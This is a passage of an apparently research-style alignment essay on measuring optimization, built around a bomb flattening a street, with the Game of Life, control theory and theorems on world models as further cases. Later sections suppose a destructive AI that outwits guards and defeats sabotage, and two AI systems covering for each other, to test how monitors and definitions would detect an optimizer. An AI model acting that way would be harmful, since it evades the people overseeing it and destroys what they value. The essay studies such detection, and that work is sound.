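A megajoule is roughly what an electric kettle uses in eight minutes, and a blast that flattened a street would release far more. The street's 200 bits are less than one part in 10²⁴ of the entropy that even one megajoule of heat produces at this temperature. To export those 200 bits, builders would need to release only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat, the energy of a single ultraviolet photon. But a resting adult releases a megajoule of heat in about three hours, so builders also increase the world's total entropy by far more than 200 bits.

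The same explosion in an empty field would also produce about 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits of entropy per megajoule without destroying anything, so nearly all the entropy that a blast creates has no connection with the houses. Total entropy rises in demolition, in construction and in boiling a kettle, and its rise doesn't measure how unusual it is for a street to be flattened. The argument establishes only that a blast needs no precision to produce ruins, and that anyone who gives each microstate equal weight should not be surprised to find them.

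Removing entropy is also different from producing an improbable result. On an ordinary day, our uncertainty about which of the ten houses will be standing is only 0.0002 bits, so the blast can't remove more than that. Yudkowsky calls his measure a kind of negative entropy, but nearly all of the blast's 200 bits against the no-bomb baseline come from shifting probability from the houses standing to the houses being destroyed, rather than from reducing uncertainty.

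Daniel C prefers an entropy that doesn't depend on anybody's probabilities, because a demon with a full memory can't free up space by changing an observer's beliefs. If we divide phase space into cells of equal volume, a state's entropy is then the Kolmogorov complexity of its cell's label. Typical rubble has higher entropy than an orderly state because the rubble's label takes longer to describe.

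This removes the choice of probabilities but not the choice of cells. A program could store the intact street's exact microstate in 100 bits, add the laws of physics and the time since the blast, and compute where every fragment lies. So the exact ruins are hardly more complex than the exact houses, apart from the fixed length of the laws. Rubble becomes complex when we use coarser cells and lose the small details the calculation needs.

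### A world that loses information

Rischel's reply depends on physics being reversible, as we can see by considering different laws. The mathematician John Conway's *Game of Life* takes place on a grid of square cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

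These rules destroy information. A board with one live cell and an empty board both lead to an empty board, so you can't work backwards from the result. Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, gives a theorem that Edward Moore and John Myhill each helped to prove in 1963. In games of this type, two finite patterns can lead to the same result if and only if some patterns can never arise from any earlier board. Conway's game has such unreachable patterns, called Gardens of Eden. Banks and colleagues built the first one in 1971, in a box of 33 by 9 cells.

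Life also has something like explosions. One famous pattern of five live cells grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles into a scattering of small objects, some motionless and some blinking, and six *gliders*, small patterns that move away across the grid. Random boards also change rapidly for a while and then leave sparse debris, which enthusiasts call ash.

Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, measured how sparse this debris is. They filled square grids of up to 512 by 512 cells at random, with 30 percent of cells alive on average, and ran each one until it settled into a repeating state. For the largest grid, they averaged over 40,000 final states. They estimate that the share of live cells on an unlimited grid would settle at 2.872 percent, give or take 0.001 percentage points. Nearly all surviving objects belong to about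 a dozen types, each two to five cells across.

The starting density seems to matter little. In the newsgroup post *Ash*, Shintyakov (2008) reported a final density of 0.02798 almost regardless of how full the board was at first. A newsgroup post is weaker evidence than a published simulation, but the two figures are close enough to give nearly the same number of bits.

To find that number, let a fair coin decide whether each cell is alive, so that every pattern on n cells has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The number of patterns in which a share of at most p is alive, for any p up to one half, is no more than 2^(nH(p)), where

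H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For p = 0.02872, H(p) is about 0.19. Multiplying the number of patterns by the probability of each gives

probability of debris this sparse ≤ 2^(−n(1 − 0.19)) = 2^(−0.81n)

On a patch of 100 by 100 cells, this comes to at least 8,100 bits. A patch with 350 live cells, instead of the expected 287, would still score at least 7,800. Ranking boards by how few cells are alive therefore gives Life's explosions a far higher score than the street ever reached, even though each cell responds only to its eight neighbours and nothing on the board represents a goal.

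In our universe, a process that took random starting points to such a small set would have to send thousands of bits of entropy somewhere else, but in Life those bits disappear. Life also undermines the case for treating all patterns as equally likely, because the best argument for equal weights in physics was that the laws preserve them, and Life's rules don't. If coin tosses set every cell on a board, the 297 cells in a given 33 by 9 box have a 2⁻²⁹⁷ chance of forming that first Garden of Eden, and one step later the chance is zero. If the baseline were boards that had already run for a long time, debris of average density would score only about one bit.

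The street resembles Life more than its physics would suggest. Its particles never lose information about the past, but a list of standing houses does, because every pattern leads to ten ruins and the earlier pattern can't be recovered from the list. Describing the world by a few coarse features makes its laws look irreversible. Under that description, an explosion can end in a small target, even though its microstates spread over a large one.

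### Is death a small target?

In 2021 the alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar used Life to make Flint's definition precise. They represent the agent as a finite pattern and call the rest of the board its *context*. A *property* is a set of boards. A pattern is *robust* for a property within a set of contexts if the board eventually has that property no matter which of those contexts the pattern is placed in. Its basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts within which it is robust for that property. The wider the range of contexts and the smaller the property, the more the pattern resembles an optimizing system.

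Their best example is an *eater*, a small pattern that can absorb a glider arriving on the right path and then return to its original shape. They compare it to a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. A two-by-two block is more like Flint's bottle cap, because it stays put but doesn't produce anything more specific.

Krakovna and Kumar left open how to measure the size of a property. They mention counting the boards that have it, using the number of live cells or the area they occupy, and using Kolmogorov complexity. Without a chosen measure, the definition has trouble with ash, the debris left after a random board settles. For example, the property "at most 4 percent of cells are alive" on a large finite grid is a very small target if we count boards. Yet almost any small pattern is robust for it within nearly every random context, because the whole board decays to ash whatever pattern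 you put on it.

They had also listed entropy and death among the examples. A reader doubted that either was a small target, because there are many ways to be dead and, by definition, many ways to have high entropy. They replied that their example in Life had only one target board, the completely empty one, and a larger basin of boards whose few live cells were too scattered to survive. They called this a purified form of death in which "even the noise is gone". They accepted that death or high entropy in the ordinary sense might be a large target, and suggested comparing it with a black hole. The reader agreed that an empty board is a small target within Life, but thought that real death might not correspond to it.

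The calculation for ash shows that "too many ways" can be misleading, because the size of a target depends on its share of all patterns. A patch of 10,000 cells has up to about 2¹⁸⁸⁰ patterns as sparse as ash, but it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns in all. In Life, dead boards make up a vanishing share of all boards, so death is a small target. The reader's instinct that death is a large target is right for an animal in a sealed box, because the corpse and the gases it decays into have far more microstates than the living animal and its food.

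Krakovna and Kumar later withdrew the empty board as an example of an optimizing system, for a different reason. If it counts as one because a stray live cell soon dies on it, then every finite pattern does too, since a stray cell also dies in the empty space around it. The same reader didn't mind this result. If two planets 20 light years away are about to collide, they will do so whatever people do on Earth, so the collision is robust in the universe as a whole. The reader's solution was to treat parts that can't affect one another as separate systems. That helps locate the cause of the collision, but it doesn't make the collision less robust.

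### The black hole

A commenter on the essay, crediting Kumar, raised another hard case for Flint's definition by asking whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy turns the galaxy into a system that optimizes for an even bigger hole. Over ordinary periods it mostly doesn't, because a star can orbit a black hole as steadily as it orbits anything else of the same mass. Flint's definition similarly excludes orbiting satellites, because they don't return to their old path if you disturb them. But matter that falls into a black hole never comes out again as matter, so over a long enough time the hole acts as a target.

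A black hole is a very small target if we describe it by what someone outside can measure. In standard physics, a settled black hole has only a mass, an electric charge and a rate of spin, so a library and a heap of sand with the same three values would make the same black hole. But it is an extremely large target if we count its microstates. The usual formula gives a black hole an entropy proportional to its surface area, which is about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷ bits for one with the mass of the Sun. The Sun has roughly 10⁵⁸ bits. Because the surface area grows with the square of the mass, two equal black holes that merge without losing mass end up with twice their combined entropy before the merger.

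Shmi suggested in 2022 that a black hole steers matter into a small part of its state space. That is therefore right about the three measurable numbers but wrong about the microstates, and the two descriptions differ far more for a black hole than for the bomb. Stephen Hawking argued in 1976 that black holes destroy information about what falls into them. If so, many different pasts would end in the same state, as in the Game of Life. Most physicists now think that the information survives and leaves in the faint radiation that black holes give off.

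## What the trigger contributes, and whether the blast responds to what it finds

The scores so far describe what happened to the street, regardless of the cause. But pressing a button to set off a bomb contributes very little, because the bomb is already in place and needs no other input. To judge the act as well as the outcome, we need to know how much of a distant effect can come from the action that started it, and how much information about its surroundings a device needs to produce that effect.

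### From the button to the street

Wentworth proved a theorem about distant effects by comparing two versions of the world. In the actual world, an optimizer produces certain outputs. In the reference world, those outputs follow some other distribution, such as a coin toss. Nothing else differs, so a given output leads to the same results with the same probabilities in both. Wentworth counts bits of optimization as the relative entropy of the actual distribution from the reference distribution. You can measure these bits at the optimizer's outputs or at anything the outputs affect, and the theorem is

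bits at the result ≤ bits at the action

To prove this, you can calculate the joint relative entropy of the action and the result in two ways. The first adds the bits at the action to whatever the result contributes once you know the action, which is zero because each action leads to the same results with the same probabilities in both worlds. The second adds the bits at the result to whatever the action contributes once you know the result, which can't be negative. Both sums give the same total, so the bits at the result can't exceed the bits at the action. A reader pointed out that this has a textbook connection to the second law of thermodynamics and explains why rooms don't stay tidy.

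Suppose a button sets off the bomb, and somebody is certain to press it. If the reference is a coin toss that decides whether to press the button, the press scores one bit, so the flattened street can score at most one bit. If the reference is a person who presses the button with probability 2⁻²⁰, the press scores 20 bits and the flattened street scores almost 20.

The street can also score fewer bits than the press. If the bomb works only half the time, the street has a 1/2 chance of being flattened in the actual world and a 1/4 chance if a coin toss decides whether the button is pressed. The press still scores one bit, but the street scores only 0.2. The possibility of an earthquake can lower the street's score too. If an earthquake would flatten the street with probability 2⁻²⁰, and the reference person presses the button with the same probability, the street is twice as likely to be flat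 in the reference world as it would be without the earthquake, so it scores 19 bits instead of 20.

When the reference world has a working bomb, the street can score 200 bits only if the chance of a press there is at most about 2⁻²⁰⁰. The baseline that gave 200 bits earlier removes the bomb instead. Pressing the button in that world does nothing, so the same press has different effects in the two worlds and Wentworth's theorem doesn't apply. The table, which assumes that without a blast the houses collapse independently, includes a case where somebody presses the button in both worlds. In that case the press contributes nothing, and all 200 bits come from the presence of the bomb.

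| Reference world | Bits at the button | Bits at the street |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb in place, a coin toss decides | 1 | 1 |
| Bomb in place, press has probability 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | 20 |
| Bomb in place, nobody ever presses | Infinite | 200 |
| No bomb, somebody certainly presses | 0 | 200 |

### Choosing the reference action

One commenter illustrated the theorem with an online game that accepts about 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second, or 36 million in an hour. Even a perfect player couldn't bring about an event in that hour unless its probability was already at least 2⁻³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Wentworth agreed with this reading.

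Another commenter objected that the theorem takes random inputs as the reference, whereas a game character usually stands still when the player walks away. If the reference is no input, anything the player does has probability zero under it, so the bits at the action are infinite and the theorem excludes nothing. If the reference is random input, the conclusion follows almost directly from the fact that an outcome must be at least as likely as the inputs that produce it.

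The bomb's button raises the same difficulty. An unattended button stays unpressed, so "nobody ever presses" is a natural reference, but it sets no limit on the street's score. A coin toss does set a limit, but it is an unrealistic model of how people decide whether to set off a bomb. For the game, someone suggested a player who acts from habit, modeled from statistics about which inputs tend to follow which. The equivalent for the bomb is how often people with access to such a button press it. That would give a finite score, perhaps 20 bits, though it would depend on whose habits you used. Wentworth accepted that his work didn't cover where the reference comes from, and that this is much like asking where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from.

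A third commenter imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. Random typing has a reasonable chance of producing so few lines, so by this measure the sender has done little optimization. Wentworth agreed, but added that choosing a specific goal for the superintelligence would take more bits. Similarly, the person at the bomb's button can choose between a flat street and an intact one, but can't flatten only the corner house.

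### Switches and passwords

A comment under *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* describes a button that opens or closes many doors at once. Pressing it only chooses between two arrangements of the doors, even though each one looks like a very small target because it fixes every door's position. Whoever wired the doors had already ruled out all the other arrangements. By this reasoning, the person who presses the bomb's button contributes one bit, and whoever built and placed the bomb accounts for the rest.

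That post was a response to *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock*, in which Wentworth conjectured that observing one more bit of the world lets a system perform at most one more bit of optimization. He measured optimization by giving the system a random goal and asking how much an observer could learn about the goal from the outcome. The more outcomes the system can reliably choose between, the higher it scores.

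His starting example has a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an action that is also 0 or 1. The outcome is 0 if the two match and 1 if they don't. If you can't see the hidden bit, both outcomes are equally likely whatever you do. Seeing it lets you choose the outcome, so one bit of observation gives you one bit of control.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on attempts by a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. A channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds about once in 2⁵⁰ tries, and so transmits about a billionth of a bit on average, while one who has seen it transmits about a million bits. The conjecture is therefore false, because observing 50 bits gave the sender about a million bits of control.

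For a bomb with a 50-bit firing code, the gain is much smaller: the owner goes from almost no control over an intact street to one bit, because there are only two results to choose between. Ten bombs with separate controls, one for each house, would give ten bits. This measure depends on how many results the operator can choose between, and the rarity of ruined streets doesn't affect it. It is therefore a good measure of control, but it doesn't reflect the amount of damage.

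*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* also looks for the hidden requirements of a lock. It models the world as a row of bits that change according to reversible rules. A simple lock, which swaps two bits if two others match, needs three basic operations and two "fuel" bits set to known values beforehand. After use, the fuel bits look random, which the post compares to chemical combustion.

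One reader objected that a stolen game account is useful only to someone who already knows the game. The post agrees that if you write out the rules of the world in full, you always need more bits of knowledge than you gain in control. But real laws of nature are regular enough to have short descriptions, so the post concludes that there is no firm limit, though the world must already contain something like a lock. In the bomb's case, someone else has supplied both the lock and the fuel.

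### Brute force

In the discussion of Wentworth's 2022 post, Jermyn gave a reason to exclude the bomb that doesn't depend on who built it. He argued that a bomb reliably reaches its end state only because almost nothing can withstand that much energy, much as people can easily overcome a few ants. He suggested that the premise might also need to require the successful action to be specific to the starting situation. That would exclude the bomb, because it does the same thing everywhere.

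This condition fits Ruthenis's case for the conjecture, which relied on the need to predict outside influences. A device strong enough to overwhelm those influences doesn't have to predict them, so we can't infer from its success whether it contains a model.

In the same discussion, a commenter called tailcalled suggested that an optimizer needs enough "energy" to control the level below it. The bomb literally floods an area with energy. Tailcalled thought the idea might also apply to markets with Dutch disease, in which a boom in one export, such as gas, draws money and workers away from other industries. Flint agreed that a purely algorithmic account of optimization leaves something out. A very general planning program connected to real sensors and motors would do almost nothing interesting because it would be too slow. Planning is therefore not enough for remote control, though it may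 still be necessary.

Tailcalled returned to the subject in *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*. In the usual picture, an agent takes in information, updates a model and chooses an output, and energy plays no part. In the post's example of a video of moving cubes, scratches and lighting may account for most of the information, but the cubes' motion involves far more energy and is usually what we want to predict. A critic replied that most energy, such as the heat in the oceans, is useless, and that the energy that matters is the energy available to do work, which exists only in low-entropy states.

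The critic's distinction is physically correct, and a bomb is a compact store of this available energy. The energy explains why the bomb works regardless of the details of the street. But we can't measure steering by the amount of energy or by the entropy the blast produces. Jermyn's condition is more promising if we can measure how much an action depends on the situation.

### How much a device has to find out

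Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, supply such a measure. They consider a system in an uncertain starting state and a controller that acts on it. A controller that ignores the starting state is *blind*, and one whose action depends on it is *sighted*, in the terms of *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*. That post compares earplugs, which muffle whatever arrives, with noise-cancelling headphones, which pick up the incoming sound and play its inverse. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem is

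entropy removed ≤ most that a blind controller could remove + information about the starting state

Information here means the mutual information between the controller's action and the starting state. It is zero if the controller always does the same thing.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004) give a proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that treats each action separately. Whenever a sighted controller chooses a particular action, it does what a blind controller would do if it always took that action and started from the same, narrower range of states. On those occasions, it therefore can't remove more entropy than the blind maximum. The same limit holds on average across all the actions, when entropy is measured with the action known. Knowing the action has already reduced the uncertainty about the starting state by the mutual information between them, so the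 limit on the total reduction is the blind maximum plus that mutual information. An observer who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result as one who does, so this limit also holds for that observer.

Suppose the street is equally likely to be in any of its 1,024 patterns of standing and ruined houses, which gives it 10 bits of entropy. The blast turns every pattern into ten ruins, so the entropy falls to zero. The bomb does this without any information about the street, because an action that doesn't depend on the street's state can remove all 10 bits.

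Suppose a device could only flip houses, turning a standing house into rubble or rubble into a standing house. Without observing the houses, it couldn't remove any entropy, because any fixed set of flips only rearranges the 1,024 patterns. Choosing the flips at random doesn't help, since Touchette and Lloyd show that a random mixture of actions never beats the best single action. To be sure of ending with ten ruins, the device has to check all ten houses and flip those still standing, which takes 10 bits of observation. If it checks only seven, 3 bits of entropy remain. If it checks all ten with a sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time, it gains 5.3 bits of information and removes the same amount of entropy.

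The bomb and the flipping device produce the same ten ruins from the same starting patterns, but only the flipping device has to detect the starting pattern. This comparison makes Jermyn's complaint precise, although it depends on recording only which houses are standing. If we also count the positions of the bricks, the blast raises the street's entropy from 210 bits to 300, so there is no reduction to explain.

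In other systems, a controller that cannot measure the system's state will fail. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a simple chaotic equation, in which small differences grow at every step, and a controller that kept the system near a chosen point by making small adjustments. Differences kept growing under every adjustment it used. For one target, the theorem implies that the controller needs at least 0.59 bits of new information per step to stop the uncertainty from increasing. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, a controller whose sensor rounded its readings came close to the theoretical limit, and none did better than that limit. A flattened street, by contrast, stays flattened without further measurement or adjustment.

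The phrase "most that a blind controller could remove" covers every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. *Proof Explained* shows why with a guessing game. A computer holds a string of five bits. If you guess it correctly, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose you know the string is one of two, each equally likely. One more bit of information lets you guess correctly and removes the remaining bit of entropy. If you guess blind, you are wrong half the time and the entropy rises by about 2.5 bits, so the one bit of information improves the result by about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because a blind guesser who started with a known string could keep the entropy at zero, so the blind maximum is zero.

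This large blind maximum also limits what an observer can infer. A device that removes more entropy than the maximum must have information about its surroundings, but one that removes less may or may not. Having information also doesn't guarantee success. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* gives the example of a player who sees all five bits of a string like this one and always enters the opposite of each, which achieves nothing.

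### A builder, a pathogen and a planner

Suppose a builder clears whatever is on the site and always puts up the same ten houses. All 1,024 starting patterns lead to the same result, so the builder removes 10 bits of entropy without using any information about which houses were standing. The bomb does the same, so a rule that required such information would exclude both.

The builder does respond to what happens during the work. A bricklayer finds each brick, checks that the wall is level and corrects it if it isn't. In Touchette and Lloyd's version of their theorem for continuous control, the rate at which a controller removes entropy can't exceed the blind rate plus the rate at which it gains information. A bricklayer gains information all day and a bomb gains none, but a machine that cast identical houses in moulds would gain hardly any either. It could remove entropy by the first of Daniel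 C's three methods, releasing waste heat instead of taking measurements. Someone who watched only the machine at work would miss the knowledge that went into designing the moulds.

Flint's pathogen, which leaves a whole population coughing, doesn't seem to respond to what it finds either, if it affects everyone in the same way. Jermyn replied in Wentworth's discussion that such a pathogen isn't robust, because immune systems adapt and people develop vaccines. If the pathogen evolves in response, it starts to resemble Flint's species that spreads and remakes its surroundings, the example Jermyn found most confusing. Natural selection has something like a world model, in DNA adapted to the environment, and something like a very short-sighted planning process, in how individuals choose mates. Jermyn suspected that world models and planning might not be the right concepts.

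Applying the information measure doesn't require settling that question. Suppose a population is vulnerable to exactly one of eight variants, each equally likely, and selection always leaves that variant. The surviving variant then carries 3 bits of information about the population. The evolving pathogen responds to the population it meets, though no single virus particle has a model or a plan.

Flint gave a similar example in which a computer sends out simple robots each day, modelled on those that did best the day before. Engineers could speed this up by training a program on the robots' video to predict how well a design will do, then searching for designs predicted to do well. The improved system has an obvious world model and search process, but the original one already adapted without them. A system can therefore carry information about its surroundings without the structure that Wentworth's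 conjecture predicts.

A planner who chooses to use a bomb may have an excellent model of the street, but will press the button whichever houses are standing, so the press carries no information about them. A timer that set off the bomb would score the same. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem can't distinguish the planner from the timer, because once a bomb is available, the blind maximum is the full 10 bits.

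*Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of the theorem. Its example is an agent whose goal is to go out suitably dressed for the weather, but who can also stay at home. Staying at home makes the outcome completely predictable, so a blind agent can remove all the entropy without achieving the goal. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that an agent who nearly always dresses correctly has looked at the weather.

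The post's remedy is to measure how far the results fall short of a goal. For a goal that should always be achieved, this shortfall is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of achieving it, averaged over the possible situations. An agent that always succeeds must have at least as many bits of information as the smallest shortfall a blind agent could achieve. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, a blind agent does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to take an umbrella, which leaves a shortfall of one bit. An agent that always makes the right choice must therefore have at least one bit of information about the weather.

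The planner's relevant information may be about the bomb's controls. *Proof Explained* leaves open how to detect whether a policy models how its actions work, as well as the state they act on. The goal-based measure can capture part of this if we treat the wiring as variable. Suppose only one of 1,024 buttons is connected to the bomb, and each is equally likely to be the one. A blind agent allowed one press does best by choosing at random, with a shortfall of 10 bits. A planner who flattens the street every time must therefore have at least 10 bits of information about the wiring. If the same button is always connected, the requirement drops to zero, and a weight that falls on that button does as well as the planner.

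## Which choice serves which purpose in alignment

No single baseline and description suits every purpose in alignment. A researcher might measure optimization to warn of damage, to detect an optimizer, or to prove something about a system's internal structure. A measure meant to warn of damage should flag a bomb, but one meant to prove that a system contains a world model should not, because a bomb has none.

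### Measuring damage

*Defining optimization* gives a common reason for wanting a definition of optimization: powerful AI systems are dangerous because they can strongly optimize their environment. A measure meant to warn people of this danger must give a high score when something destroys what they value. Against the equilibrium baseline, a flattened street scores 0.00001 bits and a flattened city would also score practically nothing, so that baseline is useless for this purpose.

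The natural approach is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the bomb, and to describe both by features people value, such as houses and lives. The no-bomb baseline alone would give any rare event a high score. If somebody painted all ten front doors purple overnight, the street might score as many bits as it would if a blast flattened it.

Even with a suitable description, bits measure how surprising the damage is, which can differ a lot from how bad it is. The bomb scored 6.6 bits in the city under bombardment, where the street already had a 1 in 100 chance of destruction each day, and 20 bits in peacetime with the shared-cause baseline. But the residents lose the same ten houses in both cities. Subtracting the number of ruins expected without the bomb gives 9.9 ruins in the bombarded city and 9.99999 in peacetime. This is a difference in expected utility, the only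 kind of measure that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's six requirements allow. We need this difference to measure damage, though we can't learn anything about steering from it.

Bits can still help decide when to sound an alarm, because a threshold in bits limits how often ordinary events set it off. If a monitor reports every street whose damage scores at least 20 bits, ordinary events will trigger it at most about once in a million street-days, or roughly once a year in a city with 3,000 streets. The expected loss shows how much each alarm matters.

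The baseline needs adjusting when there is a backup, such as the bomber's second bomb. If two AI systems are each certain to flatten the street when the other doesn't, an overseer should compare the result with a world in which both are idle, and attribute the loss of ten houses to the pair.

### Looking for an optimizer

The bomb's 200 bits are almost no evidence of an optimizer, because they only measure how unlikely it is that ten houses would collapse independently. The optimizer explanation should instead be compared with an explosion. Suppose an explosion would flatten the whole street with probability 0.99, and so would an optimizer that wanted it flat. The ruins are then equally likely under both explanations and don't favor either. This would remain true if the houses were so sturdy that their collapse on an ordinary day had a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

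Yudkowsky's condition that no simpler mechanical account will do also suggests a way to look for better evidence. *Measuring Optimization Power* applies this condition to systems that we disturb ourselves. In the explosion example, we can therefore change something on the street and see whether the houses still fall.

Suppose the police disarm the bomb the night before. If the bomb was the only threat, the chance that something else flattens the street the next day is 2⁻²⁰. If somebody is determined to flatten it and would find another way half the time, the chance is 1/2. Finding the street in ruins therefore favours the second explanation by a factor of 2¹⁹, or about half a million. Even if you had thought that only one disarmed bomb in a thousand had such a person behind it, the odds would now be about 500 to one that this one did. The ruins are evidence about whoever found another way,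 because the disarmed bomb could not have flattened the street.

Selective damage can also be evidence. Suppose explosions on eight streets each flatten nine houses and leave one standing, and every surviving house belongs to a relative of the same suspect, who has one relative on each street. If accidents spare one house in ten at random, the chance of this pattern is one in 100 million. If the suspect set the explosions and was able and willing to protect the relatives, the pattern is nearly certain, so it provides 26.6 bits of evidence for this explanation over accident. This assumes you had the list of relatives beforehand, because otherwise you could search for some connection between the surviving houses.

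An explosion may also be evidence of an earlier optimizer, such as the people who built the bomb. *Measuring Optimization Power* allows for this by calling a Toyota Corolla an "optimized" object, one that is valuable mainly for what people can do with it. A bomb is an optimized object in the same sense. Its effects are evidence that somebody was good at making bombs, but they don't show that the bomb itself would try another method if its first attempt failed.

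Yudkowsky's condition depends on what the observer can predict. He notes that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to think of a human as having goals, because it could predict the human's behaviour as we predict the moving parts of a machine. This dependence is reasonable in a method of detection, but it would be a problem in a theorem about what systems contain, because a system's contents don't depend on how clever its observer is.

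### A premise for a theorem

Bombs would probably be a counterexample to Wentworth's conjecture if they satisfied its premise, but the premise can also be too narrow. If it excludes a system that has a world model, the conjecture can still be true, but it won't apply to that system. This would be a serious gap if one such system were an AI whose goal is destruction.

The equilibrium baseline excludes the bomb because ruins are a large target. But it also excludes an AI that outwits guards and repairs sabotaged equipment to flatten the street, because the AI produces the same ruins and so scores the same 0.00001 bits. Some of the AI's intermediate steps, such as assembling equipment in one particular place, would score much higher, but to count them you would have to know which steps to examine.

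The equilibrium baseline also gives high scores to simple appliances. A freezer that turns 18 grams of water at 0 degrees Celsius into ice lowers the water's entropy by about 22 joules per kelvin, or 2 × 10²⁴ bits. The score alone doesn't exclude the freezer, though Wentworth's premise would, because the freezer acts only on things close by.

Jermyn's requirement, that a system respond to what it finds, works better because it excludes the bomb but includes the destructive AI, as long as the street's defences vary enough that the AI has to look at them. However, it also includes the device that checks ten houses and flips those still standing, which needs only a sensor and a switch for each house.

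*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* discusses a more extreme case, a giant look-up table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. A large enough table can reproduce any system's behaviour without planning. The post suggests excluding such tables by limiting the length of a system's description. A table for a device that observes all ten houses once would need 1,024 rows, and one for ten daily observations would need about 10³⁰. This limit doesn't exclude the flipping device, because its rule, "flip whatever is standing", is very short.

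A short rule like this works only because the device's world is simple. The post makes the same point about mazes without loops, which you can always solve by keeping to the left wall. Success in such mazes is poor evidence of planning, so the post calls for a diverse set of environments.

Another possible requirement is *retargetability*, which Flint defines as being able to give a system a different target through a microscopic change, without making the system less robust. You could make a robot carry a vase to a different place by altering a few of its memory cells. No comparable change would make a ball in a valley roll anywhere but the bottom. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the DNA in all its cells. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a web page from Altair's research group, lists retargetability among the measures that apply when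 you can locate the optimizer in one part of a system.

The bomb isn't retargetable because no small change would make it flatten only the odd-numbered houses or build an eleventh house, though a loose wire could stop it from going off. Ten bombs with separate switches are retargetable because, starting from an intact street, the switches can produce any of the 1,024 patterns of destroyed and standing houses. A destructive AI would be retargetable if its goal were stored in a small part of its memory. It might not be if training had spread the goal across billions of parameters, as a tree's DNA is spread across its cells.

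Requiring retargetability also comes close to assuming the conclusion, because accepting new goals is part of what Wentworth means by a search process. If we already assume that we can give the system a new goal and it will succeed, we have less left to prove.

| System | High score at equilibrium | Responds to surroundings | Retargetable | World model and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | No | No | No | No |
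| Ten bombs with separate switches | No | No | Yes | No |
| Freezer with a thermostat and dial | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI that plans to flatten the street | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| AI that plans to rebuild it | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

The freezer meets all three conditions without a world model, so even together they don't make a sound premise. Responsiveness is the most useful of them, since it excludes the bomb and includes the destructive AI. But it needs to be supplemented with something like Ruthenis's requirement that the system cope with many unfamiliar disturbances, which a freezer can't do.

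### Many goals instead of many bits

Richens and colleagues require breadth of a different kind. Their theorem doesn't ask how small a target the agent hits. It asks whether the agent can achieve many different goals nearly as well as possible, under these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and the probabilities of their results don't change over time.
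- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent takes a goal as an input, and its choice of action isn't random.
- A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The proof extracts a model of the world from the agent's choices. Suppose a wrecking ball has an unknown chance of knocking down a house with each swing, and builders replace the houses that fall. You give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: press the left button and then knock down at most 30 houses in 100 swings, or press the right button and then knock down more than 30. Its choice of button shows which result it treats as more likely. You repeat this with every number from 0 to 100 in place of 30. If 30 is the lowest number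 for which a perfect agent presses the left button, the chance of knocking down a house must be about 30 percent.

The same method works for every action and every possible result. If P is the true probability of some result, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate from the agent's choices satisfies

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with probability 1/2, an agent with a 10 percent failure rate on goals of up to 101 steps must encode that probability with an error of at most 0.07. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.007. Even an agent with a 90 percent failure rate relative to the best possible performance would have to encode the probability to within 0.02 if it could handle goals of that length.

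The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 2⁻²⁰, like the street's daily chance of collapse from a shared cause, the agent with 101-step goals could be wrong by about 150 times the true probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem and still estimate the probability of a disaster very poorly.

A bomb never satisfies this condition. It takes no goal as input, so it does the same thing whether the goal is "all ten houses are rubble" or "all ten houses are standing tomorrow". It always fails at the second goal, which would be easy to achieve by leaving the street alone, so its worst-case failure rate over the set of goals is 100 percent. The formula then divides by zero and sets no limit on the error, however many bits the ruins score.

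This theorem compares the agent with the best possible agent, so it doesn't need a baseline for how the world would normally go. But someone still has to choose the description. If the states record only which houses are standing, we can use the theorem to recover a model of standing houses but not of bricks.

The theorem's assumption that every state can be reached from every other is also awkward for anyone worried about destruction, because it means some sequence of actions can always restore a ruined street. If nobody can undo the damage, the theorem doesn't apply as stated.

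The length of the goals also matters. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with what happens immediately after its first action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They tested their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's requirement, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

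### Models that explain too little

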